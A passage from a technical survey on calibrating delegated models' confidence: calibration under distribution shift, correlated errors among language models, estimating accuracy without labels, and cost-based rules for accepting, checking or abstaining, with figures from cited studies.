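The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to sets with a single answer, which a caller would most like to rely on. If half of the sets have one answer and are right 84% of the time, and the other half have several answers and include the right one 96% of the time, the average is still 90%. So a caller should not use 90% in the odds formula as the probability that a particular answer is right.

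Calibrating each group of cases separately helps if each group has enough labelled examples. Calibrating for each individual case is impossible without further assumptions, so Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explore weaker guarantees in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) explains that when the inputs vary continuously, any method that guaranteed the chosen rate for every input and every possible distribution would have to return trivial sets.

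### When the inputs change

All three methods learn from past data, so it matters how well they work on data that differ from it. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a benchmark that shaped later work. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. In a separate test on online advertising data, they replaced entries such as category codes with random ones. The table shows the 75th percentile of expected calibration error, so a quarter of the altered datasets had higher errors.

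| Data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| Criteo (advertising clicks) | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling removed about a fifth of the error on ImageNet, while the ensemble removed two-thirds. Neither helped on the advertising data. Ovadia and colleagues also found that most of an ensemble's benefit came from the first five networks.

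More recent results partly agree. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks where the data changes in ways that occur in practice, including a move between the Stanford and Boston chest X-ray datasets. Ensembles again improved calibration, especially when the researchers calibrated each member before averaging. Models that started from a foundation model (a large network pretrained on broad data) were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data.

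Roschewitz and colleagues got the best calibration under shift for single models by adding photographs of unrelated textures to the calibration data, equal to about 10% of its size. This probably helps because no answer is right for a texture, so the fitted correction lowers confidence in general. The same correction often made calibration worse on familiar data, and it tended to harm ensembles. A developer who doesn't know which inputs a caller will send can't be sure whether to use it.

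*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that standard confidence corrections improved the calibration of current image models on familiar and mildly altered data, but could make it worse on the most severely altered data.

Conformal methods also lose their coverage guarantee when inputs differ from the training data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tests 12 ways of producing 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets. On familiar data, the conformal intervals contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. On harder cases, such as concrete older than any in the training data or a power plant on days hotter than any on record, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return an interval. The researchers found no systematic difference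 in how those 11 methods ranked.

The twelfth method, a weighted form of conformal prediction, gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. When too few do, it returns an infinitely wide interval, which gives the caller no usable answer. On average, it did this for 85% of the hard cases. That is reasonable when the calibration data contain almost no information about the new case, but a caller would have to manage without the tool most of the time. The few finite intervals it returned on the concrete data contained the true value only 67% of the time.

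Weighting also fails when the inputs look familiar but their relationship to the correct output has changed. In one test, the researchers used data from a low-cost air-quality sensor, calibrating on readings from before December and testing on readings from the winter. The winter readings stayed almost entirely within the earlier range, but they no longer corresponded to the same carbon monoxide levels. No method that uses only the inputs can reliably detect this kind of change.

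### Satellite models under cloud

Models that interpret satellite images show how a scientific tool's confidence can mislead. Prithvi, an openly released model from NASA and IBM, turns an image into a list of numbers that a small classifier can use to identify features such as land type. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested Prithvi and 15 other image encoders this way on four classification datasets, then added artificial clouds, sensor noise and blur to the images.

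On clear images, the encoders built for satellite data were right 85% of the time and had an average calibration error of only 0.034. At the third of five cloud levels, their calibration error was 0.400, an average gap of 40 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Nearly all the models were overconfident. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clear images, left the error at 0.403. A developer who tested only on clear images would have had no warning, because the encoders' calibration ranking on clear images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud.

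An ensemble reduced Prithvi's calibration error by 0.026 at the third cloud level but increased it by 0.027 at the fifth. This ensemble was weaker than those Ovadia and colleagues tested, because its five members shared one encoder and differed only in the small classifier on top. If the encoder loses the information that distinguishes a field from a forest, all five members lose it. A Gaussian process, a type of model with built-in uncertainty, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

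Lehmann and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Clouds changed the representations of satellite encoders less than those of encoders trained on ordinary photographs. On a scale where 1 means no change, the similarity between clean and corrupted representations was about 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for the others. With a satellite encoder, the classifier therefore received input similar to what it got from clear images, and its confidence stayed high even though useful detail was lost. The evidence is correlational, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all even though its representations also changed little.

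The clouds were synthetic, and the researchers did not retrain the encoders for each task, though retraining might have improved the results. The test still suggests that a caller could measure cloud cover separately instead of relying on the classifier to lower its confidence. Wang and colleagues' chest X-ray system uses a similar check to withhold measurements from images taken at the wrong angle.

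### Who should recalibrate?

The callee's maker can change the training, build an ensemble and fit a temperature on thousands of labelled cases, but those cases come from the maker's data, such as one hospital's archive. The operator, who runs the caller, has the actual requests but often few confirmed answers. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that nobody can choose a suitable temperature without labelled data from the new setting, and that one fitted on the original data often doesn't work there. Its alternative uses no labels and adjusts a foundation model's confidence to match that of a second model trained for the task, but the second model is itself often somewhat overconfident when the data shifts.

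The operator can recalibrate the callee's scores without access to its internals. Histogram binning needs only scores and outcomes. It works even if the maker has rescaled the scores, as TorchXRayVision does, because the operator counts how often predictions in each range of displayed scores were right. With only a few hundred labelled cases, though, ten bins would have too few cases each, so a method with one or two adjustable numbers is safer. Platt scaling, which Guo and colleagues describe, multiplies the logit by one number and adds another.

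The added number matters when a disease is more or less common than in the maker's data. Suppose a score means an 80% chance of pneumonia where 20% of patients have it, and the callee is then used on a ward where 5% do. If the scores are distributed as before among patients with the disease and among those without it, the odds fall from 4 to 0.84, and the same score means a 46% chance. An operator who knows only the local disease rate can make this correction, but not with temperature scaling, which always leaves 50% at 50% when there are two possible answers.

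Outcomes collected during normal work can mislead the operator. If doctors order a CT scan only after a positive result, the operator learns how often positives are right but almost nothing about missed cases. Repeated images of one patient also provide less information than the same number of images from different patients. Lawal and colleagues recommend splitting calibration data by whole unit, such as by engine, and the hospital equivalent would be splitting by patient.

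The maker and the operator should probably both contribute. The maker should return the full distribution and state which population and disease rates the calibration data came from. The operator should then make the final correction using a random sample of the requests the caller actually sends, and repeat it whenever the callee, the patients or the caller's rule for using the tool changes. The operator should apply this correction before the score reaches the language model, because the models in Sun and colleagues' household test gained nothing from seeing the object detector's raw scores.

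## What does agreement among several models show?

A caller that cannot get a calibrated confidence score can ask several models the same question and compare their answers. If the models err independently, they will rarely all make the same mistake, so agreement is strong evidence that the answer is right. In practice, language models often fail on the same questions and give the same wrong answers, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they erred independently.

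### Three models that agree

Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time whichever answer is true. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.2³ = 0.8%. So they agree in 52% of cases, and their shared answer is right in 98.5% of those cases. If the models always err together, they always agree, and their shared answer is right 80% of the time, the same as for one model.

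In the table's middle column, a single random draw determines whether all three models are right or all three are wrong in half of the cases, and the models err independently in the other half. All three are right in 65.6% of cases (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.512), and all three are wrong in 10.4%.

| | Independent errors | Half shared | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two models' errors | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
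| All three agree | 52% | 76% | 100% |
| Unanimous answer is right | 98.5% | 86% | 80% |
| Majority answer is right | 90% | 85% | 80% |

In the previous section's example, support from one 80% accurate model raised the caller's belief in an answer from 30% to 63%. Support from all three should raise it to 96% with independent errors but only to 73% in the half-shared case. (This assumes that the caller's own errors are independent of theirs.)

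Adding models can make a unanimous answer less reliable. With ten models in the half-shared case, a unanimous answer is right only 82% of the time, because ten independent models rarely all agree, so nearly every unanimous answer comes from a shared draw. The majority answer becomes more accurate as models are added, but its accuracy never exceeds 90%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for a statistical model in which a shared factor makes some questions harder for every voter. If each voter is 80% accurate and the voters' underlying scores have a correlation of 0.5, a vote among an unlimited number of them would still be wrong on about 12% of questions.

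Researchers often summarise shared errors as an effective number of models, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the average correlation between two models' errors. Three models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5 independent ones. This number measures how much shared errors reduce the precision of the average vote, and it is only a rough guide to how strong the evidence from a unanimous vote is. By the odds formula, 1.5 independent votes would multiply the odds by 4^1.5 = 8, while the unanimous vote in the half-shared case multiplies them by 6.3.

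### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 349 models gave to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and that 71 models gave to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen among the wrong options at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

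When two models both missed a question, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company. Pairs of more accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues found no publicly stated link between them. A caller therefore cannot assume that models from different companies err independently.

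*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAPA, a measure of similarity between two models. CAPA is the models' observed agreement minus the agreement expected from their accuracies alone, divided by the largest value that difference could have. For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65.3% by chance. If they agree on 80%, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

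More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two replies to a prompt was better. The table shows results on the same 400 pairs.

| Models | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
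| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. The correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models was only 0.07. Combining the two groups gave the highest effective number but not the most accurate vote, because the small models were wrong much more often.

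Wrong labels in the test data could explain part of the high correlation among accurate models. When a benchmark's answer is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. If 3% of the labels are wrong, two independent models that are each 95% accurate will score about 92% and appear to have an error correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change, but they did this for the small open models, whose many real errors would hide the effect. Label errors alone probably can't explain the correlation of 0.56, but the true figure may be lower.

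Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority opinion of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' effective number of independent votes was 2.2. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those, compared with almost 100% if they had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Many of the items are ambiguous, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings. But the effective number was only 2.7 on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

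Errors can look even more alike when models return probabilities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since every forecaster who thought an event unlikely will be wrong in the same direction if it happens.

### When a vote loses to its best member

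In Kohli's test, the majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, the best single model on 71.8%, and the average model on about 68%. On a second dataset, the vote scored 77.7% and the best model 84.2%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar gap, with 84.3% for a vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best one. A caller that doesn't know which model is best may still do better by taking a vote than by choosing a model at random.

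The Colombian study also reports that on 98.4% of questions, at least one of its 15 models was right, and concludes that the group "knows" the answer even when the vote is wrong. This is weak evidence of knowledge because, if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

Questions without answer options avoid this problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have been right on those 17. A statistical model that Chen fitted to the pairwise correlations between models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3% of the problems, though the estimate of the difference is imprecise because it rests on so few failures.

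Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models all fail together. For example, if three models are each 80% accurate on yes-or-no questions and their errors are uncorrelated in every pair, any two err together on 4% of questions. A unanimous answer is then right 92% of the time if all three pairs share the same 4%, but always right if the three models never all err at once. Before relying on unanimity, a caller should have a direct count of how often unanimous answers were right.

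### Asking the same model again

The easiest way to get several answers is to sample one model repeatedly. Taking the most common answer is called self-consistency. With enough samples, the caller learns how strongly the model prefers an answer, but not whether that answer is correct. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 70% of the time, that answer will almost certainly win a vote of 100 samples.

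In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers such fixed preferences could explain. They estimated a model's preferences on each question from some of its runs, then simulated independent draws from those preferences. The simulations reproduced essentially all of the agreement for five open models. For GPT-4.1, they reproduced 81% to 93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics.

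Agreement among samples still gives some indication of whether an answer is right. Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85. A caller can use the share of samples that agree as a confidence score, but must correct it against known outcomes like any other score. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions in three medical benchmarks. Of those unanimous answers, 13% to 22% were wrong, compared with 79% on a much harder set of questions.

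In that study, telling the model to argue against its answer changed none of the 746 unanimous votes tested. Retrieved evidence against the answer reversed 14% to 27% of the wrong votes and 3% to 6% of the right ones. A reversal is therefore a useful warning that the original answer may be wrong, but a vote that doesn't change is only slightly more likely to be right than before, because most wrong votes don't change either.

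Answers from different models are more independent than repeated samples from one model. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between models from one family, and 0.47 between models from different families. By the formula for the effective number, 32 samples of one model count as 1.45 independent answers, and one answer from each of four models from different families counts as 1.66. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, 32 samples of one model reached 43% accuracy, and one answer from each of four models reached 70%. Part of the gain could come from adding stronger models, but mixed panels still led by 12 to 17 points when Liu matched the models' accuracy.

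The reliability of the same four models' unanimous answers varied by subject. These answers were right 99.5% of the time on 500 mathematics problems, where wrong answers can take many values and seldom coincide. On graduate science questions, they were right 77% of the time, but that is based on only about 26 unanimous answers, six of them wrong. Liu found that some of these errors came from a shared convention, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit. Faults in the test setup may also have contributed. The panel scored only 46% on another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, although Chen measured one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 85% on questions from that benchmark.

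Changing the prompt is a weaker way to diversify errors than changing the model. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) assigned different reasoning strategies to repeated attempts at competition problems to make the errors less alike, but found no benefit. In Kohli's test, asking the nine models to reason step by step raised their error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

The same reasoning applies when a caller delegates to a subagent that runs the caller's own model. Suppose both are right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be right 94% of the time. With Liu's correlation of 0.47 for models from different families, the figure is 86%. With 0.68 for two runs of one model, it is 83%, only three points above the caller's original 80%, although the correlation will vary by task. A subagent that searches documents the caller has not seen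 can add more, because its answer rests partly on new evidence.

The caller may also judge a similar model too generously. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

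A different model can catch some of the errors that a model makes consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B made consistently. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' much higher figures, which cover only questions that both models missed. The larger Llama model presumably answered many of the questions Qwen missed correctly.

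### Estimating accuracy without answers

The evidence so far has come from questions with known answers, but a caller often doesn't have the answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for patient records, where several observers record the same fact and nobody knows the true value. Their method can start by treating the majority answer as true and counting how often each observer makes each kind of error. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of every possible answer in each case, giving more weight to observers who appear reliable. It repeats these two calculations until the estimates settle.

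The pattern of agreement makes this possible. Consider yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally common and each model is equally accurate on both. If two models with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ err independently, their rate of agreement *A*₁₂ satisfies

2*A*₁₂ − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1).

Three models give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, the accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%, provided the models do better than chance. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) generalize this calculation in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, using the covariances between classifiers' predictions.

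The method fails when models share errors, because it counts all agreement as evidence of accuracy. If three models are each 80% accurate and err independently, each pair agrees on 68% of questions, and the equations correctly give an accuracy of 80%. In the half-shared case, each pair agrees on 84% of questions, and the equations give 91%. A caller using that figure would be 99.9% confident in a unanimous answer, but unanimous answers are right 86% of the time.

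No amount of unlabelled data would reveal this mistake, because three independent models with 91% accuracy and three half-shared models with 80% accuracy produce the same pattern of votes. In both groups, all three models agree on 76% of questions, and each model is the lone dissenter on 8%. Checking 50 unanimous answers for correctness would distinguish the groups, since the caller should find about seven errors in the half-shared group and almost none in the independent one.

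The results are worse when only some of the models share errors. Suppose two 80% accurate models are copies of each other and a third is independent and equally accurate. The equations estimate the copies' accuracy at 100% and the independent model's at 68%, so the caller would ignore the only model that could correct the others. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a related example in which assuming independence leads to the opposite answer from a calculation that accounts for the shared errors.

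In Kohli's main test, Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of items, slightly below the 72.0% for a simple majority, though on another dataset it was slightly better (89.5% against 88.7%). *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) extends the method to classifiers that fall into groups with shared errors, which can help with copies but still requires some independence between groups. Because language models share so much training data, *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) does not assume any independence, and it can therefore calculate only a range of possible values.

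### What disagreement shows

If two models give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, whether or not their errors are independent. Two models that disagree on 32% of questions must have error rates that add up to at least 32%, so at least one is wrong on 16% or more. Agreement doesn't guarantee that either model is right, since two models that always agree could both be wrong every time.

When two equally accurate models disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is equally likely to be right. If one is more accurate, its answer is more likely to be right. With more than two options, both can be wrong. A third model can break the tie, but in the opening example, a two-to-one majority is right only 80% of the time with independent errors, the same as a single model, because two opposing votes cancel out.

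The models in a majority can also be closely related. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images, five of them from one family. On 2.5% of questions, the majority was wrong even though the best model was right, which the paper attributes to errors shared within the family. Gan and colleagues train a caller to overrule such majorities among chest X-ray tools.

Disagreement is still a useful warning. In Kohli's test, the majority answer was right on 90.9% of items when all nine models agreed and on 63.1% when at least one disagreed. Liu found a similar difference for computer programs, comparing their outputs rather than their code. Programs passed hidden tests 95.2% of the time when every model's program behaved the same way and 52.9% when they differed.

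Models can contradict each other even when they answer different questions. If one classifier reports a normal chest X-ray and another reports a pleural effusion, at least one is wrong. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses logical rules, such as that an item cannot belong to two mutually exclusive classes, to estimate classifiers' accuracies without any labels. On four datasets, the estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracies.

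Before treating a disagreement as an error, the caller should check that both models answered the same question. One X-ray classifier may report every visible nodule while another reports only those above a certain size, so "nodule" from one and "no nodule" from the other can both be correct.

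## When should the caller accept an answer, check it or abstain?

Once the caller has a probability that the callee's answer is right, it can accept the answer, check it or abstain, which means telling the user that it has no reliable answer. The best choice depends on that probability, how much harm a wrong answer would do, how much time and compute a check would take, and how much the user would lose by not getting an answer.

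### Chow's rule

Suppose accepting a wrong answer costs *e*, accepting a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining always costs *a*. If the answer is right with probability *p*, accepting it costs (1 − *p*)*e* on average. The caller should therefore accept when (1 − *p*)*e* ≤ *a*, or

*p* ≥ 1 − *a*/*e*.

This is Chow's rule. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), C. K. Chow proposed the cost model in 1970 and gave the best strategy for when the true probabilities are known.

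A perfect check, which finds and corrects every error, can replace abstention in the formula because it also has a fixed loss. If an error has a loss of 10 and a perfect check has a loss of 1, the caller should accept at a confidence of 1 − 1/10 = 90% or above. If the callee reports 92% but its past answers at that score were right only 85% of the time, the caller should check, because accepting has an average loss of 1.5, which is more than the check's loss of 1, rather than the 0.8 implied by the reported confidence.

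Miscalibration affects the caller's decision only if it moves an answer's confidence across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a threshold of 80%, where 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. In the example above, a callee that reports 99% when it should report 93% does no harm.

The threshold can also differ between cases. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a rejection cost that varies by case. The cost of an error can vary too. If a missed pneumonia costs 100 and the check still costs 1, the caller needs 99% confidence to accept.

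### What an imperfect check is worth

Most checks miss some errors. In the 85% case, a check that catches and corrects 60% of errors saves 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 on average, which is less than its cost of 1, so it is no longer worth running. In general, a check that costs *k* and catches a share *r* of errors is worth running when (1 − *p*)*er* > *k*. With these numbers, confidence must be below 83%.

If the caller can also abstain at a cost of 3, the average costs are as follows.

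| Probability that the answer is right | Accept | Check | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 3.4 | 3 |

The caller should accept answers above 83%, check those between 50% and 83%, and abstain below 50%. If it could not check, it would abstain below 70%.

*CASEL* (2026), a method for agents that carry out long tasks, uses a similar calculation. It describes each check by its costs and the share of errors that remain after it, which would be 0.4 here. That share can depend on the tool, the available checker and whether the action can be undone, although the paper's simulations use one constant for each kind of check.

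Checks can also make right answers wrong. If a check corrects a share *r* of wrong answers and makes a share *d* of right ones wrong, it raises accuracy only when the error rate before checking is above *d*/(*r* + *d*). For *r* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.1, that threshold is about 14%. This is the same condition as Tang and Lin's test for whether changing answers helps.

*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) applies this condition to interventions triggered when a model predicts that an agent will fail. On GAIA, a benchmark of difficult assistant tasks, no intervention beat leaving the agent alone, whichever model the agent ran on. In a setting where agents failed 89% of the time, the break-even failure rate was 82%, so the formula predicted a small benefit. That break-even rate means the intervention ruined successful runs at about 4.6 times the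 rate at which it rescued failing ones.

Many checks provide more evidence about an answer without correcting it. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much evidence several such checks provide, using 2,326 answers to competition mathematics problems from five versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. Of these answers, 99 were wrong. When a model solved the problem again from scratch, its answer matched 80.2% of the right answers and 9.0% of the wrong ones. When asked whether its own answer was correct, the model that wrote it approved 72.5% of the right answers and 54.5% of the wrong ones, with the cut-off for "yes" set as favourably as possible.

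Suppose a caller is 85% sure of an answer and can still buy the perfect check for 1. By the odds formula, the caller's confidence rises to 88% if the answer's author approves it and falls to 77% if the author disapproves. Both are below the 90% threshold, so the caller would buy the perfect check either way, and asking the author is worth nothing. If the caller gets a new solution instead and it agrees with the answer, confidence rises to 98% and the caller can accept. If it disagrees, confidence falls to 55% and the caller buys the perfect check. This lowers the average cost from 1 to 0.44, so the new solution is worth up to 0.56.

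This calculation assumes that the second attempt's errors are independent of whatever produced the original 85%, which is optimistic if the same model produced both. Solving a problem again also took about 5,400 tokens per attempt, while reading off the author's approval required no new text.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage and selective risk measure how a threshold for accepting answers performs overall. Coverage is the share of answers the caller accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold.

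The table shows this curve for the two hypothetical callees from the first section, each of which got seven of ten answers right. Callee A gave a confidence of 0.9 to six right answers and 0.4 to the other four, one of which was right. Callee B gave 0.7 to all ten. Where answers have the same confidence, the caller picks among them at random.

| Coverage | Selective risk, callee A | Selective risk, callee B | Perfect ranking |
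|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 70% | 11% | 30% | 0% |
| 80% | 19% | 30% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The last column shows the best possible curve for a callee that is right 70% of the time, where every right answer ranks above every wrong one. At a selective risk of 10%, even this callee's coverage could not exceed 78%, because at that coverage 0.70/0.78, or about 90%, of the accepted answers are right.

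Like AUROC, the curve depends only on how the callee ranks its answers, so B's curve is flat even though B is perfectly calibrated. Halving all of A's confidences would leave its curve unchanged, but a caller that requires a confidence of at least 0.9 would then accept nothing. The ranking therefore determines which combinations of coverage and risk are available, and calibration lets the caller find the threshold that fits how it weighs errors against abstentions.

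Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested this on image classifiers. Temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly moved the curve closer to the perfect one. Deep ensembles moved it most, because averaging several networks changes how the answers are ranked. Rabanser and Papernot also advise against histogram binning for this purpose, because it gives every answer in a bin the same score, so the caller can only choose among them at random. An operator who uses binning to estimate probabilities should keep the raw scores for ranking.

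A limit on selective risk can also lead to different decisions from Chow's rule, because the limit applies to the average over accepted answers and Chow's rule applies to each answer separately. Suppose half of a callee's answers are 99% likely to be right and the other half 83%. Accepting everything gives a selective risk of 9%, which meets a 10% limit. But if an error has a loss of 10 and a perfect check has a loss of 1, the caller should check the second half, which lowers the average loss from 0.9 to 0.55.

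### Unfamiliar questions

Distribution shift can damage the ranking as well as the calibration. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) showed this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, using a small language model trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested it on an even mix of SQuAD questions and questions from a second dataset, such as one built from news articles. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly and 18% to 48% of the others, depending on the dataset.

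At a confidence of 0.6, the model's answers were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. A single threshold treats these answers alike, so the model accepted too many unfamiliar questions relative to familiar ones. If all the questions had come from one source, the scores would have been too high or too low but would still have ranked the answers usefully. In the mixture, the scores were miscalibrated differently for each source, so they ranked some answers above others that were more likely to be right.

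Kamath and colleagues then trained a second model to predict whether each answer was right, using the top five probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Its training data included unfamiliar questions, but none from the test dataset.

| Required accuracy | Coverage, model's own confidence | Coverage, second model | Best possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48% | 56% | 75% |
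| 90% | 21% | 29% | 67% |

The second model helped, but it closed less than a third of the gap at 80% accuracy and less than a fifth at 90%. Some of the remaining "errors" were acceptable answers. The researchers read 100 confident "errors" from one pair of datasets and found that 62 were valid alternatives to the expected answer or slightly longer or shorter versions of it.

More recent results show that a threshold can fail by being too strict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set thresholds for a maximum error rate of 10%. A threshold set on hard questions accepted none of the easy ones, although a threshold set on easy questions could accept all of them with an error rate of 0.8%. A threshold set on easy questions accepted no hard ones, but according to the paper this was almost inevitable, because it had sorted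 questions into easy and hard by the same uncertainty score that the threshold used. The experiment therefore does not cover the more dangerous case, in which hard questions get low uncertainty scores.

As Rabanser and Papernot distorted photographs more severely, their classifiers' curves moved further from the perfect curve. A cancer detector also did worse on slides from a different hospital system. Abstaining on low scores removed a smaller share of the errors because more of them had high scores.

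### Limiting the error rate among accepted answers

Some thresholds meet the target error rate on labelled cases by luck, so an operator who chooses the loosest threshold that meets the target there will often miss it on new cases. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) adds a margin to allow for this. In that paper, models judge which of two texts people would prefer, and an answer counts as right if it matches the human majority.

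The method needs a few hundred labelled cases. It starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it calculates the highest error rate compatible with the results at 90% confidence, and it stops before this upper limit exceeds the target. For example, if 4 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the upper limit is 7.8%, which meets a 10% target but not a 5% one. Even with no errors, the method needs 45 accepted answers to establish an error rate below 5%, and 230 for 1%.

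Jung and colleagues tested the method on judgements of summaries, with 500 labelled cases and a target of 90% agreement with people. They repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| How the threshold was set | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Accept when GPT-4's confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Loosest threshold that met the target on the labelled cases, GPT-4 | 57.7% | 47.5% |
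| With the margin, using GPT-4 and two weaker models | 55.7% | 90.8% |

On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, coverage was 63.2% and 91.0% of runs met the target. The proof assumes that the labelled and new cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. In one test, the labelled and new texts came from different language models, and at least 90% of runs still met the target, with slightly lower coverage. This shift is fairly mild because both sets came from the same chatbot website.

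*COIN* (2025) and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) apply similar limits to language models' own answers. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee in return for higher coverage. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, as conformal prediction does, and limits the error rate on average over possible sets of labelled cases, so an unlucky set can leave an operator with an error rate above the target. With a 10% target and 100 accepted answers, *SCOPE* allows nine errors, while Jung and colleagues' method allows five.

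Coverage depends heavily on the model and the target. The table shows results for two of *SCOPE*'s judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations.

| Maximum error rate | Coverage, Qwen2.5-7B | Coverage, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
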